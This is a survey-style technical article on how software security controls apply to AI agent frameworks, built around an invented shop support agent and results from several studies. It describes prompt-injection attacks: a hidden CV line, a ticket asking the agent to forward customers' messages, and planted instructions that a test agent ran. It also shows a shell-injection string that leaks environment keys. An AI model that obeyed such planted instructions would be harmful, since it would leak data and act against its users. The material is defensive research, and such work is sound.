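# How Software Security Controls Are Adopted, Adapted or Neglected in AI Agent Frameworks

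## Conventional controls and the parts of an agent framework

An agent framework, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK, is a software library for building programs in which a language model chooses and calls tools. Tools are functions or services such as a web search, a shell or an email sender. Conventional security controls apply to the ordinary code in these programs. It is much less clear that these controls work for the prompts, downloaded instructions and connections to outside services that the programs also contain.

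The means in question are static analysis, dependency scanning, component inventories, secrets scanning and least privilege. All five are older than agent frameworks.

### Five controls in ordinary software

Static application security testing (SAST) searches source code for flaws without running it. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, by Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes tools ranging from those that look for any use of an outdated function to those that can verify that code implements a communication protocol faithfully. Some perform taint analysis, which traces whether untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation without passing an effective check. A developer can run SAST on a few lines of code, long before the program is complete.

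Software composition analysis (SCA) checks code that the team did not write. An SCA tool identifies the open-source libraries in a program and compares their versions with lists of known vulnerabilities, such as the public CVE catalogue. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024) extends the search to the libraries that those libraries use, preferably to any depth. It places both SAST and SCA in the CI/CD pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys software after each change. Black and colleagues ask for continual monitoring because someone may report a new vulnerability in an old library at any time.

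A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. NIST advises teams that take in open-source code to generate an SBOM at the first commit, the first recorded change to the code. Suppliers then pass the SBOM on to their users. NIST does not consider an SBOM sufficient for managing vulnerabilities, since it lists the components to look up but does not find flaws in them.

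Secrets scanning searches code, configuration and logs for exposed passwords, keys and tokens. It is best done before a change enters the shared repository, because a key found there later may already have leaked. Blocking the change at this point is called "push protection". NIST asks for another scan before deployment. Testing the running program is a poor substitute because it rarely reveals these secrets.

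Least privilege means giving a program or user only the access its task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) illustrates it with Android, which prevents an app from directly reading another app's parts of the file system. Developers choose an app's permissions when they build it, and the operating system enforces them while it runs. The other four controls inspect files.

Most conventional security controls are applied early in development, by design. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a NIST draft (Booth, Ogata et al., 2025), calls this principle "shifting left" and explains that the earlier a team deals with security, the less it generally costs to reach the same level of protection. But early checks depend on things that already exist, such as source files, a list of libraries, or a settled purpose for which to grant permissions, and with an agent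 some of these are available late or not at all.

### The parts of an agent program

Applying each control to the same invented example makes the differences easier to follow. An online shop runs a support agent that reads and answers customers' tickets. The agent is written in Python with an agent framework and sends email through an MCP server. MCP (Model Context Protocol), released in November 2024, is an open protocol for connecting agents to external tool servers. To answer questions about deliveries, the agent uses a skill that the shop downloaded from a public marketplace. The skill contains a Python script that looks up a parcel by its tracking number. The API key for the email service, a string that grants access to anyone who has it, is stored in a configuration file next to the entry for the MCP server.

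*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides such programs into agents, prompts, models, capabilities, memory and control policies. The shop's model is the language model that generates each response. The prompt is the text the model receives, including its role and the rules it should follow. The capabilities are the delivery skill and the tools, including `send_email` on the MCP server. Memory carries text from one conversation into later ones, so a sentence in a March ticket can influence an answer in June. A control policy might require staff to approve each outgoing email.

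Unlike a conventional software package, a skill is built around a text file, SKILL.md, which describes when to use the skill and how to build the command that runs it. A skill may also include scripts, a setup script and a list of dependencies. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill marketplace, in March 2026. Only 44.3% contained executable code, and the rest were pure prose. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model decides at run time which tools to call, and that the same skill can produce different calls with a different model or task.

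The word "harness" has several meanings. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses it for everything in an agent except the model. Here it means the configuration around the model, a narrower sense that is more useful for security. This configuration consists of instruction files, skills, hooks (code that runs automatically at set points), tool-server declarations and permission settings. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) studied such configurations in public repositories.

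Permission settings differ in kind from the rest. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as declarative rules that the harness enforces at run time. If the shop's settings block email to outside addresses, the harness refuses the call regardless of what the model generates. A line in an instruction file, such as "only email the customer", depends on the model to follow it, and later text can override it.

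### One turn of the loop

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and skills, relevant memory and the ticket, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a call to the delivery script, with the tracking number from the ticket as the argument.

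The model executes nothing itself. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The prompt now contains the delivery date, and the model requests a call to `send_email`. The program passes the call to the MCP server, appends the server's reply and queries the model a third time. The model produces a closing message without a tool call, which ends the turn. Real turns can be far longer. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs the same cycle, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

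According to Bolin, Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must provide their own safeguards.

Instructions, tickets and tool results all end up in one sequence of text. Codex attaches a role to each item to indicate how much weight the model should give it, but this is weaker protection than a barrier between items. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents that run on the user's own machine (OpenClaw and three similar assistants) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into a shared context.

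### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this shared context with instructions that make a model depart from its task. The injection is indirect when an attacker plants those instructions in content the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as a command. An attacker could target the shop using only its contact form, by submitting a ticket that ends with a request to forward the last ten customers' messages to an outside address.

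The article's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted passages or training models to give priority to the real instructions. But David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

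Agents need some of the instructions they find in outside content, so telling the model to ignore all of them would not solve prompt injection either. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that a tool's documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design. Similarly, an agent summarising one entry in a bug tracker may be right to follow a reference to another. They distinguish such cases from attacks by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, but current agents have trouble establishing even the text's origin.

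### Assumptions that agents strain

Static analysis depends on a program's behaviour being written in its code. Wang and colleagues use a 25-line program for the OpenAI Agents SDK to show why this is a problem for agents. A research agent has a web search tool and can hand work to a second agent, which has an email tool on an MCP server. No line of the program passes a search result to the email function. Instead, the framework connects them at run time through a list entry (`tools=[send_email]`), a declared handoff and a memory that both agents share. An analyser that follows only function calls and variables will miss the route from a web page to an outgoing email. Even one that accounts for the framework cannot predict which route the model will take, so Wang and colleagues map every route the program permits.

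Much of an agent's behaviour is set in the harness, outside the code. The 2021 guidelines by Black and colleagues define software as executable programs and explicitly exclude configuration files and permissions. That boundary was sensible for a minimum standard of code testing, but it leaves out most of what a shop would want to check in its support agent. The later draft by Booth and colleagues includes "configuration as code" among the things a team should protect from tampering.

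SCA and SBOMs work best when components do not change after build time. But an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation, and agents like OpenClaw can install new skills or modify their own code. Of the 1,063 agent setups with MCP configuration that Kapner and colleagues scanned, 24.5% named a server package without fixing its version, so even the same configuration file can fetch different code at the next installation. The sample favours repositories that advertise agent tooling, and the scan covered declarations rather than running systems, so the figure is not an estimate for agents in general.

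Like agents, browsers load new material at run time. A website's developer can restrict which scripts load and have the browser verify that a script has not changed since the developer approved it. Christodorescu and colleagues find no comparably firm safeguard for the instructions that agents load.

Someone who writes an ordinary library can also expect a developer to write and review each call to it. With a skill, the agent composes the call from the user's request and outside content, and the script runs with the user's privileges. The shop's delivery script therefore receives whatever the model copied from a stranger's ticket. An attacker can then exploit a careless line of code that would be harmless if only the person who wrote it ran the script.

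The same uncertainty affects permissions. An Android app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent told to comment on a single issue in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user asks for a summary of the issue instead, the agent needs different permissions. Nobody could have written either set before the user made the request.

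Prompt injection defeats the remaining assumption, that a program can tell data from instructions. It also complicates taint analysis. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) lists user instructions, retrieved documents, web content, memory, external tools and the model's own output as possible sources of untrusted information. Once a model has processed several of these together, it is hard to tell which input shaped which part of the result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open problem.

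Conventional controls fit some parts of an agent framework better than others. The delivery script is ordinary Python with ordinary dependencies, so a conventional scanner can read it as it is. Li and colleagues distinguish risks that carry over from package ecosystems, such as vulnerable libraries and flaws in a script, from risks native to agents. The native risks include a dangerous installation command in SKILL.md, which the model may run, and a key that a script prints to the screen, because printed output goes back into the prompt.

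### Adopted, adapted or neglected

A control is *adopted* when teams use it unchanged, as when the shop runs a standard SCA tool over the libraries behind its delivery script. It is *adapted* when someone rebuilds it to cover what is specific to agents, for instance by making an inventory record prompts, tools and skills alongside libraries. It is *neglected* when it is available but little used. For example, a framework may offer human approval for every email while most of its users leave the setting off. A control can be adopted in one part of an agent and neglected in another. These terms describe how a control is used, not how well it works, so a team can adopt a scanner that catches nothing important.

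The same tools have a separate use in checking code that coding agents write. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* describes a typical sequence that starts with secrets detection, because it takes the fewest resources, and continues with SAST, SCA and a scan of infrastructure templates. Any critical finding stops the build. These scans examine ordinary software, so a clean result doesn't show whether an attacker could hijack the agent or what the agent could reach. The same two questions apply to the coding agent's own harness, as they do to the shop's. AWS also advises developers to give each MCP server a dedicated credential with narrow access instead of their own, and to supply it through the agent's configuration, where the shop also keeps its email key.

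## Static analysis of agent code

Static analysis suits the shop's delivery script better than any other part of its support agent. The script is ordinary Python, and its most likely serious flaw is the long-known problem of untrusted text ending up inside a command.

### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

Taint analysis describes unsafe data flows with three sets, (S, K, Z). S is the set of *sources*, where untrusted data enters the program. K is the set of *sinks*, operations that do damage if an attacker controls their input. Z is the set of *sanitizers*, checks or conversions that make the data safe. The analyser represents the program as a graph with an arrow from each value to whatever uses it, and reports every source and sink connected by a path with no sanitizer on it.

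Suppose the delivery script contains these two lines:

```python
number = sys.argv[1]
subprocess.run("parcel-lookup " + number, shell=True)
```

The source is `sys.argv[1]`, the argument the agent supplied when it ran the script. The sink is `subprocess.run` with `shell=True`, which passes a string to the operating system's shell, and the shell treats a semicolon as a separator between commands. If the script receives `4711; env` as its tracking number, the shell runs the lookup for parcel 4711 and then prints the environment variables, where developers often store keys. A line between the source and the sink that rejected anything except letters and digits would be a sanitizer, and the analyser would report nothing.

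A scanner that only searches for dangerous calls cannot tell whether an agent's input can reach them unchecked. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* compares three agent tools that run the same shell command. One passes the agent's input straight to the command, another first replaces the input with a constant, and the third checks the input against a list of allowed values. The paper's analyser, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories. It could trace an input to 41% of them and detected a possible guard on 13%. Of 22 behaviours reproduced in controlled tests, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or conditions of use that kept them from being classed as vulnerabilities. These were selected cases, so 1 in 22 is not a general rate, but the number of sensitive operations in a program is a poor measure of its danger.

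### Where the trail breaks

The shop's main program is harder to analyse because a ticket's text reaches the email's address line through the framework and the model rather than through a function call. An ordinary analyser can follow the text as far as the framework's run function. It can then either stop at the model call and miss the path, or treat all model output as tainted without identifying which tools that output can reach.

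Early work concentrated on the frameworks' own code. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) looked for remote code execution (RCE) flaws, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Its tool, LLMSmith, traced chains of calls from the functions a framework offers developers to hazardous ones. In LangChain, for example, a function for querying data tables returned an agent that ran Python written by the model. LLMSmith helped find 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 13 of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers. Tracing calls was enough here because the dangerous step was built into the framework, but it helps less when the danger depends on which tools a developer has given to which agent.

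A simple remedy, used by several later analysers, is to treat every parameter of a tool function as a source, since the model supplies its value. This approach exposes the delivery script's flaw if the shop wraps the same code as a tool, but it doesn't show whether a stranger can influence the model. The analyser has to represent the agent as well as the tool to show that.

### How AgentFlow maps an agent

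AgentFlow, Wang and colleagues' analyser, first translates each framework's notation into facts in a common format. It recognises 143 constructs in five frameworks, including agent constructors, the markers that turn a function into a tool, and declarations of handoffs between agents. It also resolves aliases, tracing the name `send_email` in a tool list to the MCP tool defined elsewhere. For the shop, one of the resulting facts would be `Call(SupportAgent, SendEmail)`.

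The facts become nodes and edges. Each node is an agent, a prompt, a model, a capability, a memory store or a control policy. Three graphs share these nodes:

- The component graph links each agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory. Its edges have no direction because they only record what belongs together.
- The control-flow graph records where execution may go next. A transition is a triple (a, g, t), meaning that agent a may pass control to a tool or another agent t, subject to policy g. If the shop's staff must approve outgoing email, g is the approval rule. If there is no rule, g is empty.
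- The data-flow graph records where information may travel. Its edges run from prompts to agents, from agents to tool arguments, from tool results back to agents, from one agent to another, and in and out of memory.

AgentFlow completes the graphs for each agent before adding the links between agents. If one agent writes to a memory store and another reads from it, the data-flow graph contains a path through the store even though neither agent calls the other.

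AgentFlow then searches for risks by querying the graphs. It reports a triple of a prompt, an agent and a sensitive capability if data can flow from the prompt to the agent, control can pass from the agent to the capability, and the agent supplies arguments to the capability. In the shop example, the triple would be the prompt containing the ticket, the support agent and `send_email`.

This query has sources and sinks but no sanitizers. The control-flow graph treats an approval rule as an ordinary node on the path to the tool, so the published definition would count `send_email` as a risk even if staff had to approve every message. A developer has to check the policy nodes separately to see whether any of them would block the call.

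AgentFlow maps the routes an agent is permitted to take, which over-approximates its behaviour by including routes it may never take. A prediction of one sequence of calls could become wrong with the next ticket or the next version of the model. AgentFlow's errors are mostly false alarms, though it also misses routes that the program sets up in ways it does not recognise.

### Prompt-to-tool risks in 5,399 programs

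Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub that import one of the five frameworks. It reported at least one prompt-to-tool risk in 238 projects (4.4%), which together contained 4,357 separate findings.

| Framework | Projects | Constructs modelled | Projects with a reported risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | 3,823 | 27 | 133 | 3.5% |
| CrewAI | 947 | 15 | 10 | 1.1% |
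| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 48 | 63 | 14.3% |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 22 | 27 | 18.5% |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 31 | 5 | 12.2% |

Some of the difference in the last column may come from AgentFlow's coverage, since it models only 15 CrewAI constructs and 48 from the OpenAI Agents SDK. The projects may also do different kinds of work, so the column is not a reliable ranking of the frameworks' security. The most common danger was sending data outside the program, which AgentFlow found in 129 projects, followed by file access in 74. Database queries and command or code execution each appeared in about 40 projects.

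Two of the authors checked 100 of the reports against the source code and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but AgentFlow had misclassified the operation at its end. Thirteen of these operations were file accesses that could not change or delete anything, seven were read-only database queries, and five were calculators too restricted to run general code. Counting some of these as false alarms is debatable, because an attacker may need only read access to leak a file if the agent can also send email.

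An inspection of 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report found nine missed risks. The main causes of the misses were custom command wrappers and tools attached at runtime. The checks relied on reading code, so a confirmed report means that the program contains a dangerous path, not that anyone has made a model follow it.

AgentFlow was compared on 60 of the projects with Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, two open-source tools that recover an agent's structure from its syntax. AgentFlow analysed 59 projects and timed out on one, while Agentic Radar failed on 29. Agent-Wiz completed all 60 but recovered a median of four nodes and no edges per project, against 17 nodes and 28 edges for AgentFlow. Neither older tool recovered any data flow, which the risk query depends on most. The comparison counts what each tool found without checking it against a complete list of what was there, so it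 is better evidence of coverage than of accuracy.

AgentFlow can also generate an agent bill of materials (BOM) from the component graph, listing an agent's models, prompts, tools and memory as well as its software packages. Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three existing generators on 100 projects. Trusera's listed the most entries, 3,615, but these were mainly models and packages and included no agents. Drako's listed 141 agents and 194 capabilities without recording which agent could use which capability. Cisco's produced 141 entries and 22 relationships. AgentFlow succeeded on 98 of the projects and produced 2,295 entries and 1,008 relationships.

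The relationships matter more for security than the length of the list. The shop can learn from an entry for `send_email` that the tool exists somewhere in its software. If that entry is linked to the support agent, the shop can also see that the agent reading strangers' tickets is able to send email.

### Adding rules to familiar scanners

Most teams already use a scanner and would rather add rules to a familiar workflow than adopt a new kind of graph. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a security analysis system of the same name for agent applications that works like a conventional scanner. It follows data from tool parameters and model output to dangerous calls, and assigns higher confidence to findings inside functions marked as tools. It also checks MCP configuration files for problems such as overly broad file access and servers from unverified sources.

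Agent Audit's treatment of sanitizers shows how approximate such rules can be. If the code contains a recognised check, the tool multiplies the finding's confidence score by 0.2. One such check is `isinstance()`, which tests a value's type. In the delivery script, checking that the tracking number is a string would not block `4711; env`, which is also a string.

On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a widely used pattern-matching scanner, found 10, and Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 11, both with no false alarms. Bandit's published recall of 29.7% corresponds to a total of 37 vulnerabilities. With all 42, it would be 26.2%.

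The benchmark favours Agent Audit. The tool's developers also built the benchmark, and more than half of the vulnerabilities lie outside the data flow of ordinary code. Ten are in MCP configuration, which the two older scanners do not interpret, and twelve are exposed credentials. The result still shows that unmodified scanners overlook whole parts of an agent, but 22 samples are weak evidence of how Agent Audit would perform on a large project. Agent Audit also tracks taint only within a single function, so it would not connect the tracking number to the command if the delivery script read the number in one function and ran the command in another.

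A larger test used OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on a user's own machine. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected 446 published security advisories for its code. They wrote new rules, called ClawAudit, from the 229 advisories published before April 2026 and tested them on the 217 that came later. With its stock rules, the commercial version of Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later advisories, close to its result on the Agent Audit benchmark. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, detected 13.8%. With the ClawAudit rules, Semgrep detected 66.8% and CodeQL detected 75.1%.

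These percentages are generous because any finding in a file that the eventual fix changed counted as a detection, even if it concerned something else. On OpenClaw's current code, the rules produced about 3,500 findings in each scanner. The researchers inspected 25 from each and judged three in each sample to be correct, a precision of 12%.

Many of the false positives arose because most ClawAudit rules identify attacker-controlled input by variable name. In real code, the same names often hold trusted values, such as arguments that the owner typed on the command line. In the delivery script, by contrast, the command-line argument looks like something the owner typed, but the model copied it from a stranger's ticket. A list of variable names can't distinguish these cases, because whether the argument is trusted depends on who runs the script.

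Full taint tracking would be more precise, but it was too slow on OpenClaw's 16,433 files. Of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries for JavaScript, 21 did not finish within four hours, including the one for command injection. The same queries might finish on other codebases.

### Testing the paths by running the agent

Running the agent can separate real flaws from paths that exist only on a graph. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz as the first fuzzing framework for taint-style flaws in agents. AgentFuzz generates prompts, observes how close each one comes to a dangerous operation, and modifies the most promising. It found 34 previously unknown high-risk vulnerabilities in tests on 20 open-source agent applications.

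*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of an agent's components and labels it with the agent's existing defences and its weaknesses, which are drawn from public vulnerability reports and a model's analysis of the code. It then searches for paths from an entry point, such as an uploaded file, to a sensitive operation. For each path, a language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns that looks like normal work. AgentLens runs the conversation against the real agent, with the agent's defences on, and checks whether a security violation occurs.

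Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on five popular coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It derived 70 paths and triggered 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE numbers. Auditing each agent took about 40 minutes. As a check, they selected 20 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities, and AgentLens found 15. The same language model found at most two without the graph, so it is unlikely that AgentLens's results came merely from public reports in the model's training data.

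A purely structural description can miss some flaws, including one in Aider. When a web address appears in a conversation, Aider asks the user for permission to fetch it. A graph would correctly show a guard on that path, but Aider never checks where the address leads. A document in a repository can therefore present an internal address of the user's cloud service as a link to documentation, and a user who agrees to fetch the documentation approves a request to the internal service.

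Lv and colleagues also ran the older tools on two programs. In Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities that were confirmed on inspection, AgentFuzz found three and Agent Audit found none. In Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz none and Agent Audit three. Some of Agent Audit's false alarms in Langflow were dummy keys in test files. These results come from the developers of a competing tool, but they support the doubt that the small benchmark, with six false alarms in 22 samples, shows how many false alarms to expect in a large repository.

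Executing attacks can miss vulnerable paths, because a failed attack shows only that the conversations tried did not succeed. When Lv and colleagues repeated the test generation for Aider five times on the same graph, AgentLens triggered seven vulnerabilities in some runs and eight in others. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the five agents, so the share that AgentLens missed is unknown.

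### Questions the source code leaves open

An analyser can find the shop's instruction to email only the customer and record that it belongs to the support agent. But the instruction isn't a sanitizer, because nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. A language model can assess the instruction, but its assessment is a prediction about another model's behaviour.

Ordinary code has a milder form of the same problem. ClawAudit's rules detected at most half of the advisories about incomplete blocklists, which omit something they should block. An analyser can't distinguish an incomplete list from a complete one without information about what the developer meant to exclude.

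Tools loaded at run time are a simpler obstacle because their code may not be in the repository. The shop's program contains the address of the MCP server that provides `send_email`, but the code that sends the message is on the server. AgentSecGraph could trace an input to 84% of the operations that write files but only 11% of calls to external tools. Scanning the server's repository would help if the shop had access to it, though the operator could deploy a different version after the scan.

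The source code determines which paths an agent can take, but not whether the model will take them. Knowing the available paths is enough for some decisions. If the support agent never needs to email anyone except the customer, the shop can remove the other routes without estimating how often a model would use them. Uncertainty about the model's behaviour matters more when the risky path is also the useful one, as it is for an agent whose job is to read tickets and reply by email.

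Some analysers check narrower properties that are easier to determine from source code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops in which an agent could repeat a costly or state-changing action without an effective limit. It lists related tools, including AgentProof, which checks the structure of agent workflows, and AgentRaft, which looks for tools that expose more data than necessary.

### Scanning in the build pipeline

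These checks are fast enough to run on each change. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, and it can stop a build on GitHub when it finds a serious problem. AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds per project, although one project in twenty took more than two and a half minutes. False alarms are likely to take up more of a team's time than the scans do.

Mainstream scanners have also begun to adapt. In July 2026, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced new sinks for programs that call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These sinks are the prompts themselves, so CodeQL looks for places where a user's input enters the developer's instructions. AgentFlow instead starts at the prompt and looks for dangerous tools.

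GitHub illustrates the problem with a web program that inserts a user's choice of persona into the system prompt, where a developer sets the model's role. Checking the choice against a list of permitted personas prevents this. Another example, using the OpenAI Agents SDK, places a user's text in a tool's description. Both are programming mistakes that a developer can correct. Even with the persona check, however, the user's message still goes to the model unchecked, as ordinary user input. The shop's ticket would travel the same way, so a program can follow this advice and remain open to a malicious ticket.

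It is harder to tell whether the projects behind agent frameworks and assistants run SAST in their own pipelines. The OpenClaw advisories give only indirect evidence. Using their default rules on the code from before each fix, Semgrep and CodeQL together produced a finding in the affected file for 68 of the 217 later advisories. Routine scans could therefore have drawn attention to some of those files earlier. The developers may not have run these scanners, or they may have overlooked the findings among many others. Some of the findings may have concerned a different line from the one that needed fixing.

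## Dependency scanning and version pinning

The shop's delivery script imports libraries that nobody at the shop wrote, and a scan of the script's own code will not find the flaws in them. Software composition analysis (SCA) checks these libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities, and it works the same way for an agent as for any other program. The harder problems are that some of an agent's components have no fixed version to check, and that most of the flaws a scanner reports are in code the agent never runs.

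### How a scanner matches versions

An advisory describes a known vulnerability and gives the range of package versions that contain it. Many databases export their advisories in a common format, the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) schema. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema*, a page from an industry foundation for open-source security, lists 18 such sources, including GitHub's advisories and those for Python and Rust packages. In the matching code of the Go programming language, a version *v* is affected if it satisfies

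introduced ≤ *v* < fixed

for any range in the advisory. Suppose version 2.0.0 of a parcel-tracking library introduced a flaw and version 2.4.1 fixed it. The scanner raises an alert if the delivery script declares version 2.3.0, and stays silent if it declares 2.4.1. How the script uses the library makes no difference to the match.

The scanner must first identify which package versions the program contains. Google's *OSV-Scanner* reads the files in which developers declare packages, and can also identify the other libraries those packages need. In OSV's example, a Java project declares only log4j-web 2.14.1, and the scanner also reports vulnerabilities in the libraries that log4j-web brings in.

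Dependency declarations often don't specify an exact version. In npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, `^1.2.0` allows any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. A Python requirements file may give only a package's name. The package manager then chooses a version at installation, normally the newest that fits, and the scanner has to use an assumed version.

Developers can remove this uncertainty by *pinning* a dependency, or declaring one exact version. A pin covers only the packages that the developer declares, while a lock file also covers indirect dependencies. npm's *package-lock.json* documentation recommends committing the lock file to the repository so that every later installation is identical. However, *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains that a package cannot pass its lock file on to the people who install it.

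### Starting an MCP server without a version

The shop connects to its email server over the network. If the shop ran the server on its own machine instead, the harness might contain the command `npx -y @example/mail-server`, which fetches an npm package and runs it. According to npm, the command first looks for a copy in the local project. If there is none, it installs the package into a cache folder. The `-y` option skips the confirmation prompt, which npm also skips when no terminal is attached.

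Because the command doesn't specify a version, the version that runs depends on what is in the registry and the cache. Two employees with identical configuration files can therefore run different versions of the server. A scanner that reads only package files and lock files would miss the server, because it is listed only in the agent's configuration.

Adding a version to the command, as in `@example/mail-server@1.4.2`, pins the server but not the libraries it depends on, because the server's lock file does not come with it. The shop could pin both by making the server an ordinary dependency of its project and committing the project's lock file. The same `npx` command would then use the local copy, and a conventional scanner could check the whole dependency tree.

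### Vulnerable on the day of publication

Agent skills are a good test of dependency scanning because their authors publish them with few of the safeguards of older package registries. In their study of ClawHub, Li and colleagues screened all 48,682 skills with static analysis, spent about two person-months reviewing 3,428 flagged cases by hand, and then ran samples of the flagged skills to see which flaws an attacker could exploit. They looked for unintentional flaws and excluded malicious skills.

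Most skills declare no dependencies. The dependency scan covered the 3,188 skills with a Python requirements file or an npm lock file, and found concrete versions for 3,128 of them. Of these, 1,555 (49.6% by the paper's rounding) depended on at least one version with a known vulnerability. Those 1,555 skills make up only 3.2% of the registry.

Skill authors had pinned only 22.8% of the flagged versions. The rest came from indirect entries in lock files or from bare package names, for which the scanner chose a version that may differ from the one a user receives on installing the skill. This does not account for the overall result, since the share was 50.7% among skills with exact pins or lock files.

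In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author first published the skill. Counting only versions that the author pinned, the figure is 57.1%. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on npm, in which 93% of vulnerabilities entered dependency trees before disclosure. A closer comparison counts each pair of a skill and a vulnerability. In 58.5% of these pairs, the vulnerability was already public when the skill was published, which is still a large difference from npm. In those cases, the vulnerability had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed release was almost always available.

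Of the 1,350 vulnerable exact pins in Python skills, 85.8% came from files that five authors had produced with `pip freeze`, a command that lists every Python package installed on a machine. One author copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. These lists include packages the skill doesn't use, and each unused package can raise alerts.

Later updates seldom fixed the vulnerable dependencies. When Li and colleagues fetched the affected skills again after six months, 88.7% of the advisories still applied. By then 55% of the skills had a new release, but skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases. A check at publication would have caught most of these problems while the author was still working on the skill.

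### From an alert to a reachable flaw

A vulnerable library endangers an agent's user only if an attacker can make the program run the vulnerable part. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the skill imports the library when it runs, and whether input from the agent can reach the function described in the advisory. The table gives the results of the manual review for these and the other checks.

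| Condition checked | Cases flagged | Cases confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Skill imports a vulnerable library at run time | 1,419 | 627 (44.2%) |
| Agent input reaches the library's vulnerable function | 1,419 | 47 (3.3%) |
| Agent input reaches a dangerous operation in the skill's own code | 848 | 315 (37.1%) |
| SKILL.md gives a command that downloads a script and runs it at once | 727 | 445 (61.2%) |
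| Skill prints a real credential | 433 | 22 (5.1%) |

Of the 1,555 affected skills, 47 (3.0%) have a reachable library flaw, which is the study's main figure. A second reviewer independently checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 49.

At these rates, about 496 of every 1,000 skills with resolvable dependencies would raise an alert. Agent input would reach the vulnerable function in about 15 of those 496 skills (3.0%). A reviewer checking the flagged skills in random order would have to examine about 33 to find one of these 15.

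Most of the 47 reachable cases on ClawHub were minor. Fifteen involved a flaw in the `requests` library that leaks a password only if the user keeps a particular credentials file, and others could make the skill crash or hang. Only five (one or two skills in 1,000) involved the types of flaw that matter most for an agent, such as flaws that let an attacker run code or read files outside the permitted folder.

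### What happened when the skills ran

Li and colleagues reproduced 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, using harmless test commands and fake credentials. They exploited 21 of the 22 flaws in skills' own code and none of the 14 vulnerable dependencies. In most of the dependency cases, the skill never imported the library or never called the affected function. One web-server library contained a reachable flaw, but triggering it required a remote client rather than input from the agent.

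The researchers chose these cases to cover different kinds of flaw, so 21 of 22 is not an estimate of the rate among all flagged skills. The sandbox also delivered the test input directly to the skill. The result therefore shows that the flaws are real once hostile input reaches the skill, but not how often an agent would pass that input on.

Li and colleagues gave 200 randomly sampled flagged skills to a live agent and planted instructions in the content it read. The agent ran the planted command in 97 cases (48.5%). In 95 of them, the agent's own shell executed the command while interpreting the command line, before the skill started. Many of these skills had no flaw themselves. Only ten of the 200 skills (5.0%) ran the planted command through a flaw in their code.

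When the researchers replaced the agent's shell with a tool that passes each argument to the program as plain text, successful attacks fell from 92 (in a repeat run) to 10, without any change to the skills. The delivery script would still need its check on the tracking number, because the flaw is in the script's own code.

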